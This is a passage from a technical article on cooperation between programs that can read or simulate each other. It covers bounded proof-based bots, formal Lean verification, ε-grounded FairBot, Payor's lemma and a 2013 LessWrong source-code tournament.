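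The two programs can have different code and different budgets. Critch calls a program "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever there is a proof, at most k characters plus an allowance G long, that its opponent cooperates with it. The allowance increases with the length of the opponent's source code because longer programs take more space to reason about. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other once both budgets pass a common threshold. When E(n) is proportional to n, an allowance of seven times the square of the opponent's length meets Critch's conditions.

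### Programs with other defaults and conditions

DupocBot defects by default. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares it with its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects. When k is ten, CupodBot cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. When k is a billion, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

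CupodBot never exploits anyone, because it defects only after proving that the opponent defects too. Yet with large proof-search budgets, two CupodBots defect against each other while two DupocBots cooperate, because the outcome between copies depends on the action each program tries to prove rather than on its default action. The reasoning is the same as before with the actions exchanged. A short proof that CupodBot defects against its copy would cause it to defect, so the bounded version of Löb's theorem applies and such a proof exists.

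Critch and colleagues apply this to human institutions. Two organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. If they then open their books to each other, each may correctly conclude that the other is about to defect. Critch and colleagues recommend that such organisations first adopt a policy like DupocBot's, of cooperating once they know that the other side will. Once both have done so, they could sign what Critch and colleagues call a "cooperative affidavit", a prediction that both will cooperate, with records of mutual inspections attached. Its effect would come entirely from the policies already in place, since it would not be a contract and would add no penalties.

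This is a proposal, and the paper doesn't report that any institution has tried it. The theorem also requires agents that can derive beliefs from other beliefs, describe those derivations and refer to the resources they require. Critch and colleagues think that general reasoners would have these abilities, but they don't show that a company's staff reason in a way that fits the theorem. They also asked whether Löb's theorem has a more direct proof that refers to itself as a whole and needs no intermediate sentence like ψ. The affidavit's wording is modelled on the proof they hoped for.

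Another of their programs, CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent"), cooperates if it finds a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". When two CIMCICs play each other, a proof that both cooperate easily extends to a proof of this statement, and finding that proof makes both cooperate. By bounded Löb, CIMCIC therefore cooperates with its copy, and also with DupocBot. It is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate if it does.

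The programs can also act probabilistically. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. If q is at least one half and the budget is large enough, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or at least 90% when q is 0.95.

DupocBot can defect against a cooperative opponent whose code is so convoluted that no proof about it fits the budget. It therefore rewards cooperation only when that cooperation is "legible", meaning easy enough to verify. Critch and colleagues suggest that this could push a population of programs towards readable code, but they leave the conditions for that as an open problem.

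### Swapping cooperation and defection

Critch and colleagues left ten open problems, including the match between DupocBot and CupodBot. They conjectured that the outcome is (D, C), with DupocBot defecting and CupodBot cooperating. They pointed out that symmetry doesn't prove this. The two programs are mirror images, and if that guaranteed opposite actions, DupocBot would have to be the one that defects, because it is unexploitable. But exchanging C and D in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker, so a statement about cooperation might have a proof that just fits the budget while the shortest proof of the mirrored statement about defection is slightly too long.

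Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap in 2026 by choosing the proof system with care. Critch and colleagues had allowed any extension of Peano arithmetic that met certain efficiency conditions. The new system, called S, is Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each action, and an extra axiom. According to the axiom, one of the symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, but it leaves open which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. The argument then goes as follows:

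1. Take any proof in S and exchange the two action symbols throughout. The axioms of Peano arithmetic don't contain these symbols, so they stay the same. The extra axiom turns into a mirrored version, which S also includes as an axiom. The result is a valid proof of the mirrored statement, and it has exactly the same length.
2. A statement therefore has a proof within budget k exactly when its mirror image does.
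3. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot. CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects against CupodBot. These statements are mirror images, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate while CupodBot defected. That is impossible, because DupocBot is unexploitable.
5. Both searches therefore fail and both programs take their default actions. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

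Step 3 has a technical difficulty. A statement of arithmetic can refer to a program only through its code number, and exchanging the two action symbols doesn't change a number. If the statement contained DupocBot's number as an ordinary numeral, the swap would leave DupocBot where CupodBot should be. Duclaux and colleagues instead refer to each program by an expression that contains the action symbols, so exchanging the symbols turns the expression for DupocBot into the one for CupodBot.

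The outcome holds at every budget the two programs share. At a budget of zero this is obvious, since neither program can find a proof and each takes its default action. At large budgets it is strange. DupocBot does defect, and CupodBot would defect too if it could prove this, but the shortest proof is always longer than the budget. With the payoffs used earlier, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0.

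This settles the problem for S, which is designed to treat the two actions alike. In a system that represented cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, the first step would fail, and the problem would need a different argument.

### A program that always defects

Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in one of the 2022 examples, which concerns DIMCID, "defect if my cooperation implies defection from the opponent". DIMCID, which was meant to prevent exploitation, looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and defects if it finds one. In an exercise marked as easy, Critch and colleagues answered that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot.

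With a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against every opponent. It defects when it can prove the conditional "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. Then "I cooperate" is provably false, and in formal logic a conditional with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion. DIMCID can therefore prove its conditional without considering its opponent, and it defects. Since a short proof that DIMCID defects would lead it to defect, bounded Löb implies that it does defect. DIMCID therefore behaves like DefectBot. CIMCIC avoids this because its cooperation makes the premise of its conditional true, so it still has to prove something about its opponent.

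The correction also settles the match between DupocBot and DIMCID, another question left open in 2022. Since DIMCID always defects at large budgets, DupocBot never finds a proof that DIMCID cooperates, and both defect. Critch and colleagues had used bounded Löb to show that two DIMCIDs defect against each other, but overlooked that the theorem also applied to this easier-looking match. Even programs of half a dozen lines are evidently hard to reason about by hand, which is a good reason to have a machine check the results.

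### Proving that a search has failed

Other matches remain undecided because one program would have to prove that the other's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues devised CupodTrollBot as a test case. It looks for a proof that its opponent is literally CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Against DupocBot its search fails, so it cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate only if it can prove that CupodTrollBot does, and that requires proving that a search through every proof of up to k symbols fails. DupocBot has only k symbols for its own proof, and listing and rejecting every candidate would take vastly more.

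A short proof that a search fails may sometimes exist, but not always. Suppose a program called AntiBot searches for a proof in S that it defects against its own copy, cooperating if it finds one and defecting otherwise. If the search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate, and S would have proved a falsehood. Since S is sound, the search fails and AntiBot defects. If every failed search with budget k left an action that could be proved in at most k symbols, there would be a proof within AntiBot's budget that it defects. AntiBot would then find that proof and cooperate, which is a contradiction.

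For CupodTrollBot, the answer depends on how long consistency proofs have to be. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. S can't prove its own consistency, but it can prove Con(n) for any particular n, because there are only finitely many proofs to check. Duclaux and colleagues cite a result of the logicians Friedman and Pudlák that a proof of Con(n) must have at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, whether a proof of about n symbols exists is an open question.

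A contradiction lets you prove anything in a few more steps, so if some statement has no proof of up to k symbols, no contradiction has a proof of up to roughly that length. If DupocBot proved within its budget that CupodTrollBot's search fails, that proof could therefore be extended into a proof of Con(n), for n slightly below k, in only slightly more than k symbols. If no proof of Con(n) is that short, DupocBot defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates. If DupocBot's search succeeds, both cooperate.

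Duclaux and colleagues studied all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against itself. They settled 69 and showed that the other nine depend on questions of this kind. The table gives the outcomes for the programs discussed here when both have the same large budget, with the row program's action first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot | CIMCIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
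| **DupocBot** | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C | C, C |
| **CupodBot** | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D | open |
| **CIMCIC** | C, C | D, D | C, C | open | C, C |

CupodBot against CIMCIC was another of the 2022 problems. Critch and colleagues had ruled out only the outcome where CupodBot defects and CIMCIC cooperates, and the other three outcomes are still possible. Duclaux and colleagues showed which proofs would have to fit within the budget for each of the three to occur.

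PrudentBot runs into the same obstacle. Critch and colleagues had asked whether a version with limited resources exists, and Duclaux and colleagues defined one. It runs PrudentBot's cooperation test and DefectBot test with a budget of k symbols each. The original relied on the stronger system PA+1 for the DefectBot test. Duclaux and colleagues remark that for bounded programs the only counterpart to a stronger system is a larger budget, yet their PrudentBot has the same budget for both tests. It cooperates with DupocBot, CIMCIC and its own copy if sufficiently short proofs of failure exist, and defects against all three if they don't. Nobody knows whether this version can cooperate with itself.

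### What the Lean proofs establish

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify step by step. A small core program, the kernel, does the verification. Their code has about 159,000 lines, including some 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months to write. The researchers designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure, while agents built on Anthropic's Claude language models wrote most of the code. The kernel checks each proof regardless of who wrote it, so the agents' reliability doesn't affect whether the theorems are valid.

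About 96,000 of those lines prove that S can verify its own proofs without the verifications becoming too long, which earlier work had assumed. Critch had expected the verification of a proof of length n to have a length E(n) proportional to n, and the 2022 paper assumed this. Duclaux and colleagues proved a much looser bound, a polynomial of degree 16. That is still enough, because the bounded Löb argument applies it only to proofs whose length is at most some power of log k, and the sixteenth power of such a length is far below k when k is large.

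If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions, but the kernel can't check whether the definitions describe anything real. Here, readers have to trust ten basic definitions and an existing library of formalised logic. One of the ten definitions specifies how a program is encoded as a number. The programs are expressions in a small purpose-built language, with instructions such as "play this action", "simulate that program" and "search for a proof". The theorem about DupocBot is about one of these expressions, so to apply it to a Python program, someone would also have to show that the Python code behaves the same way.

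*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a separate formalisation, is in the 2026 programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference. It covers nine programs that search for proofs of limited length, and the machine-checked proofs of how they play each other were written by hand. The paper also presents a pipeline of AI agents that takes a description of a strategy in ordinary language and produces a machine-checked theorem about the outcome. Without help, the pipeline reproved 40 of the 45 results. People could use a tool like this to find out what their strategy would do before they committed to it, even if they couldn't write a formal proof. The weak point is the translation from ordinary language into a formal program. If that program differs from what the person meant, Lean will correctly verify a theorem about the wrong strategy.

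*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* claims the first Lean 4 formalisation of proof-based open-source game theory. Duclaux and colleagues say theirs is, to their knowledge, the first mechanisation of the theory with limited resources. The claims overlap, since the nine programs in the ICML work also have limited budgets. Duclaux and colleagues don't cite that work, but they do describe ModalAgents, a 2026 Lean library by A. M. Berns that formalises the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues without any limit on proof length.

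### Running the search

Duclaux and colleagues state that DupocBot's proof search is finite and could in principle finish, but that carrying it out is "computationally impractical". They therefore prove what the programs would do instead of running them, and use the outcomes to study equilibria and partial transparency.

The simplest proof search tries every possible text in alphabetical order, and the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. With an alphabet of 64 characters, there are more than 10^180 texts of 100 characters, and a useful proof about another program would be much longer than that. Many of the theorems guarantee cooperation above some budget without calculating it. Two of the 2022 problems were about filling this gap, first with a version of provability logic that tracks proof lengths, and then with an improved Haskell calculator that reports how long a proof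 each match requires.

Critch and colleagues were more optimistic about running such programs, because the theory doesn't require them to search proofs in alphabetical order. If both copies of DupocBot start with the proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. But the programmer must have that proof in advance, and its details depend on how both programs are written. Proof assistants such as HOL and Coq offer a compromise by searching with rules of thumb that favour promising steps. Agreeing on a standard implementation would make the search fast, but it would limit how differently the programs could be written and bring back some of the coordination that CliqueBot needed.

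Faster search also helps more with cooperation than with defection. A program can stop as soon as it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, but it has to rule out every possible proof within its budget to be sure that none exists there. If it gives up early and defects, it remains unexploitable, but its opponent might have cooperated.

A designer can therefore use a Lean theorem to confirm that two programs of a specified kind would cooperate if they had the resources to finish. The theorem doesn't provide those resources, and proving it doesn't involve one program reading another and acting on what it found. Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that two DupocBots with a better search method could reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary retail computer, and asked how different their code could be before this stopped working. Duclaux and colleagues made progress on four of the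 ten problems, but not on this one.

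## Cooperation by simulation and by probabilistic belief

A program can also predict its opponent's action by running the opponent's code. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld published a way to keep two such programs from simulating each other forever: each occasionally cooperates without running anything. Two players can then cooperate fairly easily, but larger groups need additional mechanisms. In unfinished work, other researchers have kept the logic of the proof-based programs and tried to replace proof with high probability, starting from a simpler theorem related to Löb's.

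### Why plain simulation never ends

If programs A and B each run the other's code and copy the result, each run starts another, and neither program ever returns an answer.

Howard's time limit makes the programs stop, but it doesn't make them cooperate safely. Suppose A simulates B for up to a million steps. The simulated B also simulates A for up to a million steps, so A's limit runs out first, and A falls back on its default action. If the default is to defect, two copies of A defect against each other, and if it is to cooperate, any opponent can exploit A by running for a million steps and then defecting.

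### The ε-grounded FairBot

Oesterheld's program, from his article *Robust Program Equilibrium*, is the ε-grounded FairBot. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe its two rules:

- With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
- Otherwise, simulate the opponent's play against this program and copy its action.

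Suppose two copies meet and ε is 0.05. Each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the chain averages 1/ε = 20 runs, counting the original program's own. The chance that it goes past 100 runs is about 0.6%, and the chance that it never ends is zero. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the action of the one it ran, so both players cooperate however long the chain is.

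DefectBot does badly against this program. With probability ε it meets unconditional cooperation and earns 5. Otherwise the simulation reveals its defection and it earns 1. Its average is

5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε,

which is 1.2 when ε is 0.05. Cooperation would have earned 3, so constant defection doesn't pay as long as ε is at most 0.5.

A player could also defect only some of the time. Let d be the probability that the player's program defects against ε-grounded FairBot. A simulation shows a defection with probability d, so ε-grounded FairBot defects with probability (1 − ε)d. With the usual payoffs, the player's average comes to

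3 − (1 − 3ε)d − (1 − ε)d².

This never exceeds 3 if ε is at most 1/3. Above that, a program can earn more than 3 by defecting occasionally. At ε = 0.4, for example, a program that defects one time in six earns about 3.02. Two ε-grounded FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium only when ε is at most 1/3, which is a stricter limit than the one needed to deter constant defectors.

Unlike FairBot, the program isn't strictly unexploitable, because it sometimes cooperates with a defector. Against DefectBot it averages 0.95 when ε is 0.05. Lowering ε to 0.01 raises that to 0.99 but lengthens the average chain to 100 runs. Like FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

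Two versions of ε-grounded FairBot cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and use different values of ε. Only one player needs the random rule, since a plain simulator that meets an ε-grounded FairBot also gets an answer eventually. Cooper and colleagues add that the program is easy to implement and works against opponents that nobody can interpret, such as large neural networks, where a proof of what the opponent will do may be difficult or impossible to find.

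The action at the end of the chain determines the outcome. If both programs defected with probability ε instead of cooperating, the defection would pass back up the chain in the same way, and both would defect. By contrast, the default action of a proof-based program such as CupodBot doesn't determine how it plays against a copy of itself when budgets are large.

### A repeated game inside one decision

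The chain of simulations resembles a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. The innermost program plays the first round, the program that simulated it plays the second round after seeing the first, and so on outwards. Only the outermost action counts towards the payoffs. In this analogy, ε-grounded FairBot plays tit-for-tat, because it cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action.

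Oesterheld used this resemblance to define a family of programs, the ε-grounded πBots, where π is any policy that turns the opponent's last action into a reply. The programs can therefore use strategies from repeated games, but only those with a memory of one round, because each program has access only to the action it has just simulated.

A memory of one round is too short for some two-player games. Cooper and colleagues describe a trust game in which player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it. If player 1 sends it, player 2 receives $6 and is either greedy, keeping $4 and returning $2, or charitable, keeping $2 and returning $4. Suppose the players want player 1 to send the money and player 2 to be charitable about half the time. A single greedy action is then no evidence that player 2 has broken the arrangement. Oesterheld's programs can't sustain this arrangement, or any other equilibrium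 in which player 1 sends and player 2 randomises. Cooper and colleagues' programs can, because they examine a longer history.

### Three or more players

With three players, a program that simulates both of the others starts two new simulations, each of which may start two more. Cooper and colleagues call the result a hydra. At ε = 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number grows from layer to layer. If each program either stops or simulates both of the others, the process has about a 5% chance of ever finishing.

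Each program could instead pick one of the others at random to simulate. This limits the number of simulations, but it fails in games where the punishment must target the defector. In one of the paper's examples, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If all three cooperate, each gets 6.

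Player 2 gains 5 by defecting. Player 3 can respond by defecting, which deprives player 2 of the 3 that player 3 would have provided. Player 1 can take away another 3, for a total loss of 6. Neither punishment is enough without the other. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 defected unprovoked or was punishing player 3, so it doesn't know whom to punish.

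Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs access to the same random sequence, a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Their correlated ε-grounded πBot works as follows:

1. Count how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, choose the action that the policy prescribes for the first round.
3. Otherwise, simulate every player's program, including its own, in each of the T earlier rounds. To place a program in an earlier round, remove numbers from the front of the sequence before handing it over.
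4. Apply the policy to the complete record of those rounds.

The simulations must end, because each one starts with fewer numbers left before the stopping point. A simulated program can't distinguish the simulation from the real game, because a shortened random sequence looks like any other random sequence.

Although the method halts, different branches repeat the same simulations so often that the average running time is infinite when at least two of the programs have ε below one half. Storing and reusing each result makes the average finite. At ε = 0.05 there are 19 earlier rounds on average, so three players need about 57 distinct simulations.

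### What shared randomness adds

With a shared random sequence, these programs can support any payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their actions and that give every player more than their threat point. This covers some outcomes that Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't, because his players randomise independently. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and a lone defector gets 10, players who randomise independently and in the same way can average at most about 3.3 each. Programs that read the same random number can use it to decide who defects, and average 5 each.

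Without shared randomness, a player can sometimes defect profitably because the others don't all notice. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects against two cooperators, the defector gets 14, and the other two get nothing. Any two pirates can hire a lawyer to enforce a split that gives everyone 9.

Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout each simulation. Pirates 2 and 3 simulate this program separately, with their own random numbers, so each sees a defection with probability 3/4, but they both see one with probability only 9/16. Pirate 1 averages 10.75 if they respond to defection by hiring the lawyer, and about 10.66 if they respond by defecting. No other response lowers the average to 10, so these programs can't keep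 all three pirates cooperating. Programs with a shared random sequence can, because pirates 2 and 3 see the same simulated history and respond together.

Other designs share this weakness. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, no simulation-based programs in the class they consider can achieve every outcome Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Some such programs do better than their own, and exactly which equilibria are possible is still an open question.

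The difficulty disappears when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in the game with the fines. A player who defects in that game with probability q gains 5q but loses at least 6q(1 − ε) on average from the punishments. Cooperation is therefore stable without a shared sequence if ε is at most 1/6.

### When simulation has a price

These results assume that computing time doesn't reduce a player's payoff. If each simulation reduced it even slightly, two ε-grounded FairBots would no longer be in equilibrium. Either player could switch to CooperateBot, still earn 3 and avoid the deduction for simulating. The other player would then have a reason to switch to DefectBot.

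Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied simulation at a cost in a 2023 paper at IJCAI, an AI conference. In the trust game, if player 1 can't predict player 2, player 2 will be greedy, so player 1 keeps the $3 and player 2 gets nothing. Now suppose player 1 can pay $0.10 to learn exactly what player 2 will do. Always paying can't be an equilibrium, because player 2 would then always be charitable, and player 1 could save the $0.10 by sending the money unchecked.

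There is an equilibrium in which player 1 checks half the time and otherwise sends the money unchecked, while player 2 is charitable 90% of the time:

- If player 1 sends unchecked, the average return is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = $3.80.
- If player 1 checks and keeps the $3 whenever player 2 is greedy, the average is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 − 0.10 = $3.80.
- If player 2 is charitable, player 1 always sends, and player 2 gets $2.
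- If player 2 is greedy, player 1 sends only when not checking, and player 2 gets half of $4, again $2.

Both players do better than the $3 and $0 they would get without simulation, although player 2 still cheats one time in ten. The outcome without simulation also remains an equilibrium, since it isn't worth paying to simulate a player who always cheats. If simulation costs more than $0.50, the better equilibrium disappears, because player 1 would rather keep the money.

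### Payor's lemma

Proof-based programs avoid the chain of simulations, but the argument for their cooperation relies on Löb's theorem and its self-referring sentence. Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, presented a shorter route that uses a lemma by James Payor:

If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

Let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) reads □x → x as a kind of trustworthiness: if the group verifies that it will cooperate, then it does. The lemma's assumption is then that the group cooperates once it has verified its own trustworthiness. The proof takes four lines:

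1. □x → □(□x → x). If x is true, then so is "if □x then x", and the box rules carry this over to what is provable.
2. □x → x, from line 1 and the assumption.
3. □(□x → x), because PA has just proved line 2.
4. x, from line 3 and the assumption.

The proof introduces no extra sentence, because x itself has the structure the argument needs. It also doesn't use the rule □A → □□A, on which Löb's proof depends. Critch counts about six lines of logic for this proof and about eighteen for a version that first proves Löb's theorem.

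Let E be the statement that agents A, B and C all cooperate, and suppose each agent cooperates if it can prove □E → E. Together these policies give □(□E → E) → E, so by the lemma all three cooperate. The agents may use different proof systems, as long as each extends PA.

For formal proofs, however, this agent behaves like FairBot. Löb's theorem, applied inside PA, gives □(□E → E) → □E, and line 1 of Payor's proof gives the converse. Waiting for a proof of trustworthiness is therefore equivalent to waiting for a proof of cooperation. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* proposed a two-player "Payorian FairBot" in March 2026. According to the title of a July follow-up, it "was just the original FairBot".

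The new argument is nevertheless easier to follow with the levels used earlier for modal agents, as a commenter on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* showed. Suppose x is false at some level. By the lemma's assumption, □(□x → x) is false there too, so at some lower level □x is true and x is false. But if x is false at that lower level, the same reasoning shows that x is also false at a level further down, so □x can't be true at the lower level. This contradiction appears two levels below the starting point, whereas the Löbian argument in the March post needed four. The March post's author found two levels more natural because they match the thought "I imagine you imagining me".

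### From proof to high probability

Real agents rarely have proofs about each other, so it would be useful to replace "provable" with "very probable", but Löb's theorem fails after this change. Suppose you believe a statement when you give it a probability above some threshold, say 0.9, and let x be the statement that a fair coin will land heads ten times in a row. You don't believe x, so the statement "if I believe x, then x is true" has a false premise and counts as true, and you can be nearly certain of it. A probabilistic Löb's theorem would then require you to believe x. Demski (2025), in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, makes the general point that you can be confident your opinion about x is accurate while thinking x very unlikely.

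Löb's proof fails for probabilistic belief because uncertainty accumulates. The proof relies on the rule that if a and a → b are both provable, so is b. When a and a → b each have a probability above 0.9, b is only guaranteed a probability above 0.8, because the two chances of error add up. The proof would need b to stay above 0.9 as well.

Payor's proof needs a weaker rule, as Demski (2023), in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, noticed. If the system proves that a implies b, then b is at least as probable as a, and nothing is lost. Line 1 of the proof uses only an implication of this kind. Demski could therefore replace the box with B throughout and keep the whole argument, given two assumptions:

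- If the system proves a, it also proves that a has probability 1.
- If the system proves a → b, it also proves that a is no more probable than b.

Demski regarded the result as provisional. The two assumptions are consistent, but the easiest way to satisfy them is to give every statement probability 1, which is useless. Sensible probabilities need further axioms, such as one that gives disproved statements probability 0. Demski had not shown that the assumptions are consistent with these further axioms, and they may not be. The system can express sentences about their own probability, such as "this sentence has probability below one half", and careless axioms about such sentences produce contradictions.

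In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Kumar (2023) tried to fill the gap with a logic that Paul Christiano and others had already shown to be consistent. Kumar also described how the agents would behave. Suppose three agents have thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Each considers the statement "if it is more than 90% probable that everyone cooperates, then everyone does", and cooperates if the statement's probability exceeds its own threshold. The probabilistic lemma implies that all three cooperate.

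Kumar's argument assumed that a statement has probability 1 exactly when it is provable. Demski replied that this is false in Christiano's logic, where the sentence "this sentence has probability below 1" must receive probability 1 although it is neither true nor provable. This objection defeats Kumar's proof but doesn't show that the lemma fails in that logic. Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused" while standing by some of its core intuitions.

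Even if the proof were repaired, Christiano's logic would be a poor model of the uncertainty that matters here. It gives every provable statement probability 1, and if two programs halt, their actions are provable, so an agent using the logic would be certain what such an opponent would do. Real uncertainty about a program comes mostly from lacking the time or means to work out what it will do. Kumar also accepts that the probabilities are uncomputable.

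An unpolished draft, *Probabilistic Logic <> Oracles*, proposes using reflective oracles instead. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program consults the oracle. When the probability equals the threshold in the question, the oracle may answer at random, which avoids paradoxes. The draft claims that the same threshold agents would cooperate in this setting, but it only sketches the argument and warns that parts may be wrong.

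A commenter on Kumar's post considered unreliable agents, which only probably cooperate once their condition holds. If each of three agents cooperates with probability above 0.9, all three cooperate with probability above 0.7. Demski pointed out that the argument then proves only that the agents assign this probability to cooperation. Whether they cooperate depends on how good their estimates are.

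Demski still had no general decision procedure for the probabilistic case in November 2025. Critch's agents apply to a known game in which someone has already defined "cooperate", and it wasn't clear how to extend them to other decisions. The LessWrong reference page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, says the lemma possibly has a probabilistic version.

### What each method requires of a real agent

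| | Simulation | Proof | Probabilistic belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access to the opponent** | The ability to run it on a chosen input | Source code that a proof system can describe | Enough evidence to estimate what it will do |
| **Computation** | About 1/ε runs between two players | A search for a proof within a length limit | Probabilities for statements about those same probabilities |
| **Main obstacle** | Opponents that don't halt, or that detect the simulation | Proofs that are too long or too hard to find | No proven method that a computer can carry out |

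Researchers disagree about whether simulation or proof is more practical. Critch, in *Acausal Normalcy* (2023), argues that proofs are much more efficient, because a program can finish an argument about an argument where a simulation within a simulation would run out of memory. Cooper and colleagues consider simulation more practical, because a program can run code that it can't analyse. Critch's argument is strongest when both programmers have written code that is easy to reason about and know which proof to look for. Against an arbitrary opponent, a program may never find the proof, while an ε-grounded FairBot only needs to run the opponent's code.

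Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and proof "two sides of the same coin", because a completed simulation proves what the simulated program does. This is true for an opponent that always acts the same way on the same input, but if the opponent randomises, one simulation gives only a sample of its behaviour.

Simulation can also work without the source code if the opponent accepts queries. An ε-grounded FairBot never examines the opponent's text, so it could send its own code to a remote program and copy the answer. CliqueBot and FairBot would not work here because they need to read the opponent's source code. But the program that answers must be the same one that later plays. It must also be unable to tell a query from the real game, or it could cooperate in the query and defect in the game. In the theorems, a program cannot tell them apart because it receives the same kind of input in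 both cases. A real program with access to a clock or a network connection might be able to.

A simpler danger is that the opponent never halts. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined when programs fail to halt, and restrict the programs so that no player can stall on purpose. In practice, a simulator would need a time limit, and if it defected when time ran out, it would also defect against opponents that were merely slow.

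## Tournaments between programs written by people

People can submit any program to a tournament, so each entry must deal with opponents that were not designed to suit it. Members of LessWrong have run at least three tournaments, in 2013, 2014 and 2020, in which programs could read or run their opponents before acting.

### The 2013 source-code tournament

Alex Mennen ran what was, as far as he knew, the first contest in the summer of 2013, a few months after the workshop at which Barasz and colleagues developed their theory. Each entrant wrote a function in Scheme, a programming language in which programs can easily take apart or execute the text of other programs. The function received the opponent's source code and had to return C (cooperate) or D (defect). Each pair of programs played one round. If both cooperated, they scored 2 each, and if both defected, they scored 1 each. If only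 one defected, it scored 3 and the other scored 0.

Each program had ten seconds to run. If it took longer, crashed or returned an invalid move, it scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent scored as if the program had defected. Mennen chose this rule so that nobody would gain by crashing or by making an opponent crash. He also allowed only one entry per person and banned copying other people's code. This made CliqueBot useless, since no two entrants could submit the same text.

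Twenty-one people entered, and the prize was half a bitcoin, then worth about $50. The three highest-scoring programs ignored their opponent's source code and chose at random. The winning program defected 80% of the time, and the other two cooperated or defected with equal probability. The winner scored 39, and every program would have scored 40 if all 21 had cooperated in every match.

Each pair of programs played only once, so luck strongly affected the scores. Three entrants submitted CooperateBots that behaved identically but scored 24, 26 and 28. A participant later reran the tournament 100 times and published the averages.

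| Entry | What it did | Score in the tournament | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Chose at random, 50% each | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random, 50% each | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Simulated its opponents, but defected in every match of the tournament | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Cooperated with the CooperateBots, stalled and defected against the rest | 33 | 37.08 |
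| Three CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24 to 28 | about 26.1 |

In the reruns, the random programs fell to third, sixth and seventh place. But the two programs that overtook them all were close to being DefectBots, so removing the luck did not show that cooperation succeeded.

### Why the simulators did badly

Many entrants tried to predict an opponent by running its code, but a program that chooses at random may cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the match. With Mennen's payoffs, a program that defects 80% of the time averages 1.2 points against an opponent that runs it once and copies the result. It would earn 2 by always cooperating. Random play still did well because the field also contained programs that were easier to exploit. Against a CooperateBot, the same program averages 2.8.

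Simulation also takes time, which Quinn's program exploited. Unless it faced a CooperateBot, it waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent that ran it twice would exceed the ten-second limit and score 0 instead of the 1 it would have earned by defecting. Several simulators used a timer to stop slow simulations and defect, but at least one entry ran out of time against Quinn's.

Two of the people who submitted CooperateBots had reasons to think the strategy could do well. One had written a small tournament of strategies discussed on the forum. Many of these tested an opponent by checking whether it cooperated with a CooperateBot, and a real CooperateBot did fairly well among them. The other had read the same discussion and noticed that people were talking more about securing mutual cooperation than about exploiting naive opponents.

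A program that defects against a CooperateBot earns 3 instead of 2, but it fails these tests and loses the cooperation of the programs that run them. Whether defecting is better depends on how many CooperateBots and how many testing programs are entered. Quinn submitted a program that cooperated with CooperateBots, hoping it would pass such tests. Entrants also could not rely on each other's announcements. One declared publicly that his program would cooperate only with programs that cooperated with CooperateBot, but according to another participant, the submitted program defected against exactly those programs.

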